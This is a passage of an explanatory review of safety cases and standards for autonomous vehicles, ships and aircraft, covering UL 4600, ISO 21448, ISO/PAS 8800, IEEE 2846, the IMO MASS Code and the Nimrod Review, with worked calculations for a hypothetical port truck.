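Besides York's patterns, there is a set that Adelard, a London safety consultancy, wrote for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the British defence ministry's research agency. It covers safety requirements, hazard analysis, a safety monitor, a sensor that uses machine learning, and changes to the system over time (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021).

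The templates are intended as scaffolding to help engineers develop and explain their own understanding, rather than as forms to fill in, and each comes with a long discussion of the reasoning. This is sensible in a new field, where a form might give the false impression that somebody had settled the difficult questions.

The templates break an argument into small steps of a few standard kinds. One kind divides a claim into parts, and another replaces a vague claim with a more precise one. Each step should have a "side claim" that justifies it. If the port firm replaces "the detector is reliable" with "the detector missed nobody in 3,000 recordings", the side claim would be that the recordings represent the encounters the truck will have. In an ordinary safety case, engineers might leave this unstated.

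Bloomfield and colleagues also include defeaters, which are stated reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite of the claim. In the port, this could be a log from a trial in which the detector failed to report a worker at dusk. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the claim without showing it is false, such as the fact that only 60 of the recordings show dusk.

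The engineers must then address each defeater by adding evidence, changing the design or narrowing the claim, and the argument grows as they do. The firm might collect more recordings, or claim only that the detector works above 50 lux and stop the trucks in dimmer light. Bloomfield and colleagues tried parts of the templates at two workshops, where people from the defence ministry, Dstl, the United States and Germany looked for defeaters. They regard calculating the remaining doubt as a research topic, and expect that engineers will often have to judge whether a defeater is still significant.

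### A framework built on UL 4600

UL 4600 did not come with a model safety case. Four years later, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) provided an outline for road vehicles that developers could adapt. Wagner and Carlan worked at Edge Case Research, which had helped write the standard. They released the first nine levels of the argument but kept the company's templates for the supporting documents private.

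The top claim is that the "autonomous driver", the system that controls the vehicle, is safe enough for its operational design domain. Three claims support it:

- **Live It Right:** the organisations that build and operate the vehicle have sound safety management and a good safety culture.
- **Engineer It Right:** the developers followed rigorous practices to find hazards, reduce the risk and test the result.
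- **Operate It Right:** the operators keep the necessary controls in place and act on what they learn in service.

Developers must decide whether to deploy an autonomous vehicle before they have the large amount of driving data needed to show that it is safer than a human driver. Wagner and Carlan propose basing this decision on a combination of testing, engineering rigour, safety culture and feedback after deployment, which they call "positive trust balance". They do not accept the promise of later updates as an excuse for a poor initial product. However, their approach still exposes the first people near the vehicle to a risk that its developers cannot yet measure well.

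Wagner and Carlan also want safety cases to be "live". Claims would link to the latest test results and to indicators, and software would identify which parts of the argument a change affects. If the port firm retrained its detector, the software would flag that the claim about dusk needed fresh evidence. They accept that companies will need time to achieve this. A company also has to decide in advance how to respond to an indicator, because grounding the fleet for every alarm would make the service useless.

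Several companies had already published their own frameworks. Uber's self-driving division released the first in 2019, and Aurora adopted it after acquiring the division. According to Wagner and Carlan's comparison, Aurora's five main claims and Waymo's approach fit within the three pillars. Zenzic's British framework for vehicle trials has a different legal basis because it applies the ALARP test. The port firm could borrow the structure of the American framework, but "safe enough" would not settle whether the firm had to buy the second sensor.

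### Assumptions between organisations

These guides all help a developer argue that its own product is safe, while MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) covers what surrounds the product. MISRA, a consortium best known for its rules for writing car software, treats personal transport as a service made up of the vehicle, the people in it, and the road network with its supporting services. The argument's top claim is that people have taken all appropriate measures to prevent the service from harming anyone.

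The top claim may be false even if the claims for all three parts are true, because one organisation may have made a wrong assumption about another. In the port, the truck's manufacturer might assume that the lamps come on at 50 lux, while the terminal operator, which owns the lamps, might delay the timer by half an hour to save electricity. The worker at dusk would then be in danger even if both organisations had good safety cases.

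MISRA observes that no single organisation is responsible for checking that the parts of road transport work together, and does not expect this to change. It suggests that organisations document their significant assumptions about one another. The port is an easier case than a public road because a terminal operator could insist on seeing those assumptions before it admits a truck.

### The Nimrod Review

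Critics object that safety cases encourage authors to confirm what they already believe. Their main example is an RAF Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air pipe. Over the previous few years, BAE Systems, the defence ministry and the technology company QinetiQ had produced a safety case for the fleet that was meant to find such dangers.

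In 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems presented the task as complete although it had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified".

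In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more generally that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and discount the rest, which is known as confirmation bias. She thought that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe.

The objection applies to argument patterns too. York's top-level pattern begins with the claim that the system is sufficiently safe, and the engineers then look for material to support it. An engineer with 3,000 perfect recordings can use them as the test evidence straight away and has little reason to count how many were made at dusk.

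The Nimrod safety case covered an aircraft that had been in service for decades, whereas engineers following York's new guides build the safety case alongside the design and can still change the design. But a company about to launch a product after years of development also has strong reasons to believe that the product is safe.

### Three replies to the objection

Defeaters are the most direct reply, since they make the search for reasons the system might be unsafe part of the safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, now recommend a stricter form called Assurance 2.0. They see the case as a way for others to challenge the argument before someone decides whether to let the system operate. York's patterns contain a milder version, which marks points where engineers must give a further argument for their confidence, for instance in the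 list of hazards.

The same bias can affect defeaters, however. A team that believes in its detector may write down only the doubts it can easily answer. The workshops with outsiders were therefore an important part of Adelard's method, and a firm that copied the templates but skipped the workshops would lose much of the benefit.

Independent review is an older safeguard. QinetiQ was the independent adviser for the Nimrod, but Haddon-Cave found that it had supported the work without properly reading BAE Systems' reports. An audit like the one in UL 4600 might well have caught the open and unclassified hazards, because anyone could count them. It would have been less likely to catch a wrongly assessed hazard, because that takes technical knowledge and a willingness to disagree.

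Live indicators depend least on the authors' state of mind, because the data come from the system in use. In November 2004, nearly two years before the fatal fire, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave considered that this should have been a wake-up call. An indicator for duct failures in the safety case would have shown then that something was wrong, though somebody would still have had to act on it. Indicators also cover only what the authors chose to measure. The port firm will learn about misses at dusk from its scanner once it has installed the scanner and kept the records.

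### Current editions and combined use

UL 4600 has changed more slowly than its contributors expected. The second edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), revised the requirements for safety cases, hazards and sensors. A third followed in March 2023 and, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), added autonomous trucks to its scope. The panel had planned an update every year or two, but in June 2026 the American National Standards Institute's shop still listed the third edition as the most recent. The July 2026 update to SACE, its first in four years, mainly changed the verification stage.

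Recent work on road vehicles tends to use UL 4600 as the overall framework and other standards for the detail. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses UL 4600 for the overall safety case and an ISO standard for testing vehicles in defined scenarios. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) presents UL 4600 as a structure for examining the evidence behind safety claims, and discusses Assurance 2.0 alongside it.

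*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines UL 4600 with ISO/TS 5083, an international specification for automated road vehicles. UL 4600 provides the structured argument and a wide scope, including infrastructure and the developer's processes. ISO/TS 5083 contributes more on design, testing and criteria for acceptable risk. It also defines a safety case in its own way, around particular driving features and environments, so a manufacturer using both documents has to make sure the two versions agree.

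## International standards for automated road vehicles, 2022 to 2026

ISO/TS 5083 is one of several documents on automated road vehicles that international committees have published since 2022. ISO 21448 addresses harm that a vehicle causes when nothing in it has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for learned components, and IEEE 2846 covers what a vehicle may assume about other road users. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 apply to series-production road vehicles, so they do not cover the port truck, but its engineers can still use parts of them.

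### How an ISO committee reaches agreement

ISO's members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain and DIN in Germany. Each body chooses which committees to participate in actively and nominates experts to the working groups that write the texts. A full International Standard normally goes through five steps under the ISO/IEC Directives.

| Step | What happens | What the project needs to continue |
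|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A national body or a committee proposes a document | Approval from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and experts from at least four or five of them |
| Working draft | The experts write and revise the text | Agreement among the experts |
| Committee draft | Participating countries send comments, and the experts respond | Consensus, meaning that no important group maintains its opposition on a substantial point |
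| Draft International Standard | All ISO members can vote and comment for 12 weeks | Approval from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Final draft | Members vote yes or no for eight weeks | The same two thresholds |

The limit on votes against is often the harder one to meet. If the only votes come from 20 participating countries and 14 are in favour, the draft has more than two-thirds support but still fails, because the six votes against exceed the limit of five. A fairly small group of countries can therefore insist on changes, which is one reason standards tend to contain only what most manufacturing countries can accept.

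ISO put the draft of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), to a vote from 20 January to 14 April 2021. The committee made further changes before the standard was published in June 2022. For example, the draft's clause "Criteria for SOTIF release" became a clause on evaluating whether the developer has achieved safety, which leads to a recommendation about release.

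### Quicker documents that need less agreement

A committee may have useful guidance for engineers long before it can win the vote needed for an International Standard, so ISO has two types of document that are quicker to publish. A technical specification (TS) needs approval from two-thirds of the committee's participating countries that vote, and a publicly available specification (PAS) needs a simple majority of them. Neither goes to a vote of all ISO members. A PAS lasts three years, and ISO can extend it once, to a total of six. After that, ISO must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it.

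ISO 21448 began as a publicly available specification (PAS) in 2019. In turning it into a full standard, the committee extended its scope to every level of driving automation and added a clause on what developers must do once customers are using the product.

ISO also plans to turn ISO/PAS 8800 into a series of full standards, and lists the 2024 edition as due for revision. The first part of the series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (2026), was a preliminary item in March 2026 and became a registered project on 7 October. It will contain only definitions and concepts, so engineers will probably use the PAS for some time.

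The type of document also matters to a regulator deciding what to recognise as good practice. A PAS that passed by a bare majority is weaker evidence of industry agreement than a full standard, even if its technical advice is just as good.

### Harm without a malfunction

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it does not cover accidents in which every part of a car does what its designers specified. For example, a car's automatic emergency braking system could mistake a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brake hard, causing a rear-end collision, even though the camera worked and the software had no bug.

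ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF means the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise when a function works as built but is not good enough. The cause may be limited performance, such as a classifier with poor accuracy, or a gap in the specification, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign.

A limitation like this does no harm until something in the surroundings, which ISO calls a triggering condition, exposes it. On the motorway, the triggering condition is whatever makes the sign look like a vehicle, perhaps its angle on a bend in low sun. The car then brakes for no reason (the hazardous behaviour) with another car close behind (a situation in which that behaviour is dangerous), and the second driver reacts too late (a failure to regain control). Engineers can intervene at any point in this sequence, for example by improving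 the classifier, limiting how hard the system brakes when only one sensor detects an obstacle, or disabling the function where it performs badly.

The scope also includes foreseeable misuse. With a Level 2 system, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road. A driver who falls asleep does not cause a steering error but cannot correct one. ISO calls this indirect misuse. Direct misuse can trigger the error itself, as when someone switches on a motorway function in a city and the car misses a stop sign.

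### Four areas of scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios a vehicle might encounter into four areas, according to whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car follows a lorry in clear daylight | Area 2: the engineers have found that signs on bends can make the car brake |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: an unusual scene that nobody has considered, but which the car handles correctly | Area 3: an unusual scene that nobody has considered, and which makes the car brake for no reason |

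Developers try to make Areas 2 and 3 small enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable. In Area 2, they can reproduce each scenario on a test track or in a simulator and modify the car until it handles the scenario safely, which moves the scenario to Area 1. They have to search for Area 3 scenarios, for example by driving long distances on ordinary roads or collecting data from a test fleet. Once found, a scenario moves into Area 2, where engineers can work on it, as the crouching welder in the port did when somebody thought of him.

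Nobody can list what is in Area 3, so developers can only estimate how much risk it contains. They do this mainly by counting how often a vehicle behaves dangerously over a long distance.

### From accident statistics to a test distance

The method's two main quantities are the acceptance criterion, which is the level of risk the developers consider reasonable, and the validation target, which is the test result that would show the criterion has been met. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains how ISO 21448 derives the target from the criterion for emergency braking. The figures below are invented.

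In ISO's example, false braking is acceptable if it is no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. If the vehicles in a country travel 600 billion km a year and have 300,000 rear-end collisions, there is one collision every 2 million km, so the criterion is at most one false braking per 2 million km.

The developers then calculate how far they must drive without any false braking to be confident of this. If *A* is the highest acceptable rate and events occur independently, a car that is only just acceptable will complete a distance *d* without an event with probability e^(−*Ad*). Setting this to 5% gives

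*d* = −ln(0.05) / *A* ≈ 3 / *A*,

which is 6 million km. A car that is worse than acceptable would then have less than a 5% chance of passing.

This is stricter than necessary, because most false braking does not lead to a collision. If another car is following closely on 20% of occasions, and its driver fails to stop on 10% of those, only one false braking in 50 causes a collision. The tolerable rate of false braking then rises to one per 40,000 km, and the test distance falls to 120,000 km, which a small fleet could cover in a few months.

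The 50-fold saving depends entirely on those two percentages. If drivers fail to stop 30% of the time, the correct distance is 360,000 km, and the developers will have driven only a third of it.

A good car can also fail the test. A car that brakes falsely at a third of the maximum permitted rate still has a 63% chance of at least one false braking event in 120,000 km. The developers could instead plan a 190,000 km test that allows one event, which would raise the same car's chance of passing from 37% to 53%. They must choose between the tests before they start, because extending a test after a failure gives a bad car extra chances to pass.

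### Why the distances become impractical

A Level 3 system drives the car itself, and the person in the driving seat only has to take over when asked. Its errors can kill, so a developer might set the criterion at one death per 200 million km. The same formula then requires 600 million km of driving without a death, and much of that testing might have to be repeated after a major software update. A draft of ISO/TS 5083 nevertheless suggested that about as much road testing as for a Level 2 system "seems appropriate". Other evidence would then have to make up the difference.

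In work funded by the car-parts supplier Continental, Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce the test-driving distance. One is to divide a rare event into more common ones. For example, an emergency braking system may often falsely predict a collision but rarely brake as a result. Engineers can measure how often it makes false predictions and, separately, what share of them lead to braking. If they know each figure with 97.5% confidence, they know the product, which is the rate of false braking, with at least 95% confidence. To save much driving, however, they usually need to take one figure from recordings made with an older car and show that it still applies to the new one.

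Another way is to use two independent sensors and test each to a lower standard, which works only if they do not fail in the same conditions. The researchers found that every approach had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. They described their ratings as subjective and noted that there is no widely accepted amount of testing.

### Objections to the calculation

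*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen et al., 2023) identifies several errors in ISO's worked example. The most important in practice is that the example considers only one kind of dangerous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. If a car can cause rear-end collisions both by braking for signs and by braking for shadows, the two behaviours must share the acceptable rate. If they share it equally, each may occur at most once per 80,000 km. The required test distance then doubles to 240,000 km, although the same drive can provide evidence about both.

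The example also takes percentages such as "20% of occasions" from field data, as if they were the same for every car, but an automated car's decisions affect them. One that takes motorways more often will spend more time behind lorries, and so be more exposed to ice falling from their roofs. Each new system may therefore need its own percentages, and collecting them requires some of the testing they were meant to avoid.

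Putze and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, also objected that the main clauses never require developers to quantify risk. The formula is in an annex that is only informative, and the standard allows a purely qualitative evaluation. This is a weakness if an authority wants to compare two manufacturers. But requiring a number would not help much if developers had to guess the percentages behind it, and HSE has long been wary of probability estimates for that reason.

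ISO 21448 does not define "hazardous behaviour", although several of its definitions depend on the term. According to Putze and colleagues, German rules on autonomous vehicles nevertheless treat compliance with the standard as enough for a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds for learned components

ISO 21448 has only an annex section on machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to components that use AI. It also covers components that ISO 21448 excludes because they do not perceive their surroundings, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

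The engineers responsible for the whole vehicle still carry out the hazard analysis. In the motorway example, they would give the classifier's developers a requirement, perhaps a limit on how often it reports vehicles that are not there. The developers would then follow much the same steps as in AMLAS, York's process for learned components, including analysing how faults in the data could cause harm, for instance if the training images contain few signs on bends. After release, they would monitor the classifier in service and repeat the validation and approval whenever they retrained it.

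Two additions address older complaints. An annex reviews the gaps in ISO 26262 for machine learning, as the Waterloo researchers had done. A clause covers how far developers can trust the software frameworks they use to build models, a concern of the British working group in 2018.

ISO states that AI has too many applications, and changes too quickly, for ISO/PAS 8800 to set detailed requirements for the process or the product. The committee therefore concentrated on principles that each project can use to make its own safety argument. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes one such project, which applied ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 to a learned component that estimates a battery's remaining charge. Those two documents were sufficient because the component has no complex sensors, which makes it a much easier case than a pedestrian detector.

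ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that there is no sound way to do this for Level 3 systems under the existing standards. If that is right, the component's developers can follow every later step carefully and still be working towards an arbitrary error rate.

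ISO/PAS 8800 also gives little guidance on large language models, which manufacturers are starting to put in vehicles. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) considers a car in which such a model affects the steering and may respond too late. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for this case, and notes that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, or whether a model behaves as people want. Work on applying ISO/PAS 8800 continues, and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026) lists a technical report that the committee began in June 2026.

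### ISO/TS 5083 and the whole vehicle

A vehicle with an excellent learned component may still be unsafe, for example because firefighters do not know how to immobilise it after a crash. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (ISO/TS 5083, 2025) covers the whole of a Level 3 or Level 4 vehicle. A Level 4 vehicle must reach a safe state without help from a person.

The document replaced a 2020 technical report that had no requirements. It covers the work from defining the automated feature, through acceptable risk, design and validation, to operation. The operational subjects include field monitoring, repairs, software changes and the handling of crashes. One of the document's more useful additions is that developers must identify what they rely on other people to do, such as training users, instructing the emergency services or organising a robotaxi depot, and then confirm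 that it happens. MISRA's warning about wrong assumptions between organisations concerns the same problem.

ISO separates what developers must achieve from ways of achieving it, which it labels "example solutions". The main text contains 21 of these, including five on choosing an acceptable level of risk, and the annexes that develop them take up about half of the document. The British group also decided to write objectives with examples, probably because in both cases the experts could agree on what developers must achieve but not on a single way to achieve it.

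The document exempts vehicles that were already in operation or under development when ISO published it in April 2025. This saves companies from repeating years of work, but the exemption also covers the robotaxis that were already on the road. ISO registered a revision of the document on 1 December 2025.

### A following distance under IEEE 2846

IEEE 2846, published in 2022 by the standards association of the engineering body IEEE, identifies the assumptions about how other road users behave that developers must at least consider when they build a safety model into an automated vehicle. The vehicle needs to assume that some behaviour is too unlikely to plan for, because it could not drive at all if it allowed for everything other drivers could physically do, such as suddenly swerving into it from the oncoming lane.

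When one car follows another, a central assumption is how hard the car in front might brake. Suppose both are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). The automated car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. It covers 15 metres before it starts to brake and 75 metres while braking, so it needs 90 metres to stop. The car in front also covers some distance while it brakes, and the automated car can subtract this from the gap it leaves:

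gap = *vt* + *v*² / 2*b* − *v*² / 2*f*,

where *v* is the speed, *t* the response time, *b* the automated car's braking and *f* the hardest braking it assumes for the car in front.

| Hardest braking assumed for the car in front | Gap needed | Gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 15 m | 0.5 |
| 8 m/s² | 34 m | 1.1 |
| 10 m/s² | 45 m | 1.5 |
| It stops instantly | 90 m | 3.0 |

This is a simplified form of the rule in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model that researchers at the driving-technology company Mobileye proposed in 2017. The full rule also accounts for the automated car accelerating during its response time.

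If the developers assume that the car in front will brake at no more than 8 m/s², and a sports car brakes at 10 m/s², the automated car will hit it at about 42 km/h. Assuming that the car in front can stop instantly would prevent this, but it requires a gap of 90 metres. On a busy motorway other drivers are likely to move into that gap, and each one removes most of it, so assuming harder braking is not always safer.

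IEEE 2846 requires developers to state the values they assume for other road users' motion, but it does not set those values. An assessor can then ask why a company chose a particular figure. The standard's working group has separately published a review of research on how road users move, which gives developers a starting point for choosing values.

IEEE 2846 originally covered a limited set of scenarios. IEEE (2026) reports that an amendment, IEEE 2846a, added more scenarios and kinds of road user in May 2026. IEEE had already published a companion document, IEEE 3321, in April 2025, with step-by-step guidance on applying the standard's assumptions. IEEE 3321 is a recommended practice, IEEE's term for a document that gives advice rather than requirements.

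This group's members are organisations, whereas ISO's are national bodies. In May 2026 its eight voting members were Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox, all companies that develop automated vehicles or supply and work with those that do. Regulators sometimes attend, but only as observers. The companies have valuable knowledge of how their vehicles behave in traffic, but "reasonably foreseeable" is partly a judgement about how much risk other road users should bear, and no voting member represents pedestrians or cyclists.

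### PAS 1881 and British trials

Companies have to test vehicles on roads to collect the evidence that these standards call for. In Britain, the main document for such trials is BSI's PAS 1881. A BSI PAS is a different kind of document from an ISO PAS. An outside sponsor pays for it, and the Safety Critical Systems Club described it as a "fast-track, consensus-building informal standard". The government's Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles sponsored PAS 1881, working with the Department for Transport.

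BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, published on 16 March 2026, is the third edition of a specification that first appeared in 2020 and was revised in 2022 to reflect experience from trials. It requires an operational safety case and a safety management system, and it applies when someone inside the vehicle is continuously monitoring it and can intervene immediately. The new title describes this scope more accurately than the 2022 title, which referred to automated vehicles in general.

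The public had about four weeks to comment on the draft. According to ISHN's *BSI Makes PAS 1881:2026 Update Draft Available for Public Consultation* (2025), the consultation closed on 3 December 2025, and the main changes concerned:

- the assessment of routes;
- modifications to the base vehicle;
- which incidents and near misses to deal with first;
- the controls that let a person override the automated system.

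Four weeks is a third of the time ISO allows for voting on a draft standard. A manufacturer with a standards department can manage that, but a cycling charity or a small local authority whose roads are on the route would find it harder. The short period is easier to defend for a third edition than for the first, because most of the text was already in use.

The change to override controls matters because the person in the vehicle is often the main protection during a trial. BSI wants trial organisers to show that the override is reliable, both in emergencies and when the driver takes over as a precaution. Even with a brake pedal that always works, the safety driver has to stay alert enough to use it.

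The port firm could use PAS 1881 while it still has an operator in the cab. It would need other guidance once it removed the operator, when its detector would matter most.

### Choices left to the developer

A developer who follows all of these documents still has to decide what counts as acceptable risk. ISO 21448 lists four principles, which can lead to different decisions about the same product. Suppose an emergency braking system would prevent 100 injuries a year and cause 60. It passes a positive risk balance because it prevents more harm than it causes. If an older system prevents as many injuries but causes only 40, the new one fails GAMAB, a French principle that requires a new system to be at least as good as a comparable existing one. Under ALARP, the answer depends on whether an affordable change would prevent some of the 60 injuries. The fourth principle, minimum endogenous mortality,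 compares the added risk of death with the lowest natural death rate of any age group. The system would probably pass, since 60 injuries among millions of drivers would add little to each driver's risk of death.

The developer also decides how finely to divide the conditions of use. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers split an overall criterion into targets for each class of scenario. A detector can meet its target for the class "night" while failing at dusk. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that ISO 21448 uses the term "performance targets" without defining it, and that earlier research on the standard had not examined whether a target met in one condition is also met in another.

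ISO 21448 even leaves the choice of confidence level to the manufacturer. Raising it from 95% to 99% lengthens the drive in the braking example from 120,000 km to 184,000 km. A manufacturer that chose 99% and also assumed that following drivers fail to stop on 30% of occasions, rather than 10%, would need about 550,000 km. A competitor that kept the original values of 95% and 10% would need only 120,000 km, and both could conform to the standard if they justified their choices.

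## Guidance for ships, aircraft and nuclear sites

The British working group wrote its objectives (SCSC-153) for every industry because it expected autonomy to raise much the same problems in all of them. One way to test this is to follow a component from one industry to another. Suppose the company that supplies the port truck's detector develops three more versions, which detect small boats from a cargo ship, the runway from an aircraft, and workers from a robot at a nuclear site.

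For each version of the detector, the engineers must show that their images represent what it will see in service and that they have tested it enough. But each version goes to a different authority, which has its own guidance and its own view of what counts as evidence.

### Shipping rules that assume a crew

The international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight and hearing. This rule is much harder to apply to a 10-metre survey boat with nobody aboard than to a ship with an officer on the bridge. Companies that build and run such boats have long complained that rules for crewed vessels do not fit uncrewed ones.

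Britain's maritime industry published a voluntary code of practice in 2017, mainly for vessels under 24 metres long. It covers how companies should design, build and operate autonomous vessels and train the people who control them from shore. Because it is an industry document, following it does not by itself satisfy the law.

Governments have since accepted the complaint. Three committees of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, began checking its rules for such problems in 2018, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). In the preamble to IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), governments acknowledge that the existing rules were developed on the basis of a minimum crew on board.

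The new code applies to cargo ships covered by SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. These are generally ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on international voyages. IMO only invites governments to apply the code to smaller cargo ships "as far as practicable", so small vessels such as the survey boat still depend on national rules and the industry code.

### The IMO code in late 2026

IMO adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July as a voluntary instrument. Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), governments should adopt a compulsory version by 1 July 2030, and it would enter into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* records that several delegations considered this unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead.

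Before then, IMO wants an "experience-building phase" to learn from ships that use the voluntary code. In May, the working group ran out of time to plan this phase and left it to the committee's December 2026 meeting. One Sea, an industry association, had asked for standardised data collection and strict deadlines. Without an agreed reporting form, governments may collect different information, which would make the results hard to combine.

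A shipowner who uses the code starts by describing how the ship will operate. The authority of the country whose flag the ship flies, or an organisation it recognises, approves a preliminary design, reviews the tests and simulations, and then issues a certificate. A shore-based control centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates. While full-scale testing continues, the ship can operate under a provisional certificate within an area and period that the authority sets.

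The code also specifies what should happen when conditions deteriorate. Suppose fog obscures the view of the camera that feeds the boat detector. The detector is now outside its operational design domain, but the ship may continue if its radar and other systems can still keep it within its overall limits. If they cannot, the ship must enter a fallback state that its designers have planned and tested, such as holding its position. If that fails, the crew or remote operators turn to a contingency plan.

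This deals well with a detector that is known to have stopped working. It helps less when the detector misses a wooden fishing boat in clear weather, because nothing indicates a problem. The code calls for comprehensive testing, including component tests and realistic trials with remote operators. Its software chapter also requires software to be "transparent and explainable" for all decision-making processes, and a neural network can hardly meet a literal reading of that requirement. The chapter refers readers to IEC 61508 and several other software standards, none of them specific to machine learning. The company would therefore know that it had to test its detector, but not how many fishing boats to include.

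### RBAT and the conventional ship

The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) is a European method for deciding whether a ship has enough protection against such failures. The European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned it specifically for autonomous ships, and a draft in the European Commission's *Union submission to the 107th session* (2023) proposed it to the IMO. A footnote in the final code lists it among five references on risk assessment, including IEC 61508 and STPA, a general method for finding hazards in how a system is controlled.

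Users of RBAT describe what each automated function does and how it could go wrong. They then compare the worst likely outcome with the safeguards that would remain. For the missed fishing boat, the outcome could be several deaths, and the safeguards might be a radar alarm and a remote operator. The method relies less on the detector's failure rate, which nobody knows.

The safeguards must be independent. If the radar alarm reaches the operator only over a satellite link, losing the link disables both safeguards. The IMO therefore expects the assessment to cover foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and the number of independent safeguards to be proportionate to the risk.

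The assessment has to show "a level of safety expected of a conventional ship", which can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose that among a thousand conventional ships, collisions kill four crew members and one person on another boat each year. If the same number of uncrewed ships collided twice as often, they would kill two people on other boats and nobody on board. Total deaths would fall from five to two, but the risk to people on other boats would double. One of the code's objectives is that ships should be able to coexist without negatively affecting each other, which counts against accepting that increase. The shipowner and the authority still have to agree on the evaluation criteria for each ship.

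### The draft aviation standard for machine learning

Aviation has a demanding process for software in DO-178C, so its engineers have mostly tried to address the aspects of machine learning that the process doesn't cover. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes European aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), set out what a new standard would need to cover. The main difficulty was the lack of traceability between requirements and a trained model.

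The resulting document is numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator, describes the draft as of August 2025. The draft covers aircraft and air traffic systems, but only components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

It also covers only software up to level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, and the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. The committee describes this limit as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology. For a large aeroplane, a failure at level C should occur no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. At level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, the figure is once in a billion. By the formula for road tests, showing this with 95% confidence would take 300,000 failure-free flight hours at level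 C and 3 billion at level A. Aviation authorities do not ask companies to prove software reliability in this way, but at the higher levels test flying could contribute very little to such a proof.

The runway detector could therefore qualify if its failure would only add to the pilots' workload, but not if the aircraft depended on it alone to land. For cases in between, the company could combine it with an independent conventional system, since aviation's existing process lets engineers assign a component a lower level when something else would prevent the accident.

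Within those limits, the company would have to set performance and data requirements for the detector, show how it met them, and link the results to the aircraft's safety assessment. The objectives vary with how serious a failure would be. The British working group instead kept every objective for every system.

The joint committee treats a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. The draft also accepts some errors up to a set threshold, so a detector could count as "correct" even if it occasionally missed a runway, as long as it did so no more often than the requirement allowed.

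Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due six months later. The first edition leaves out human factors and information security, which separate reports cover.

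### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the EU, has developed its own guidance in parallel. The guidance centres on learning assurance, the planned work a developer does to show that it has found and corrected errors in the data and the training, and that the model performs well enough on inputs it was not trained on. EASA sets this out in a 283-page concept paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024.

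Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA's version is shaped like a W because it has an additional stage for learning. For the runway detector, the steps would be roughly as follows:

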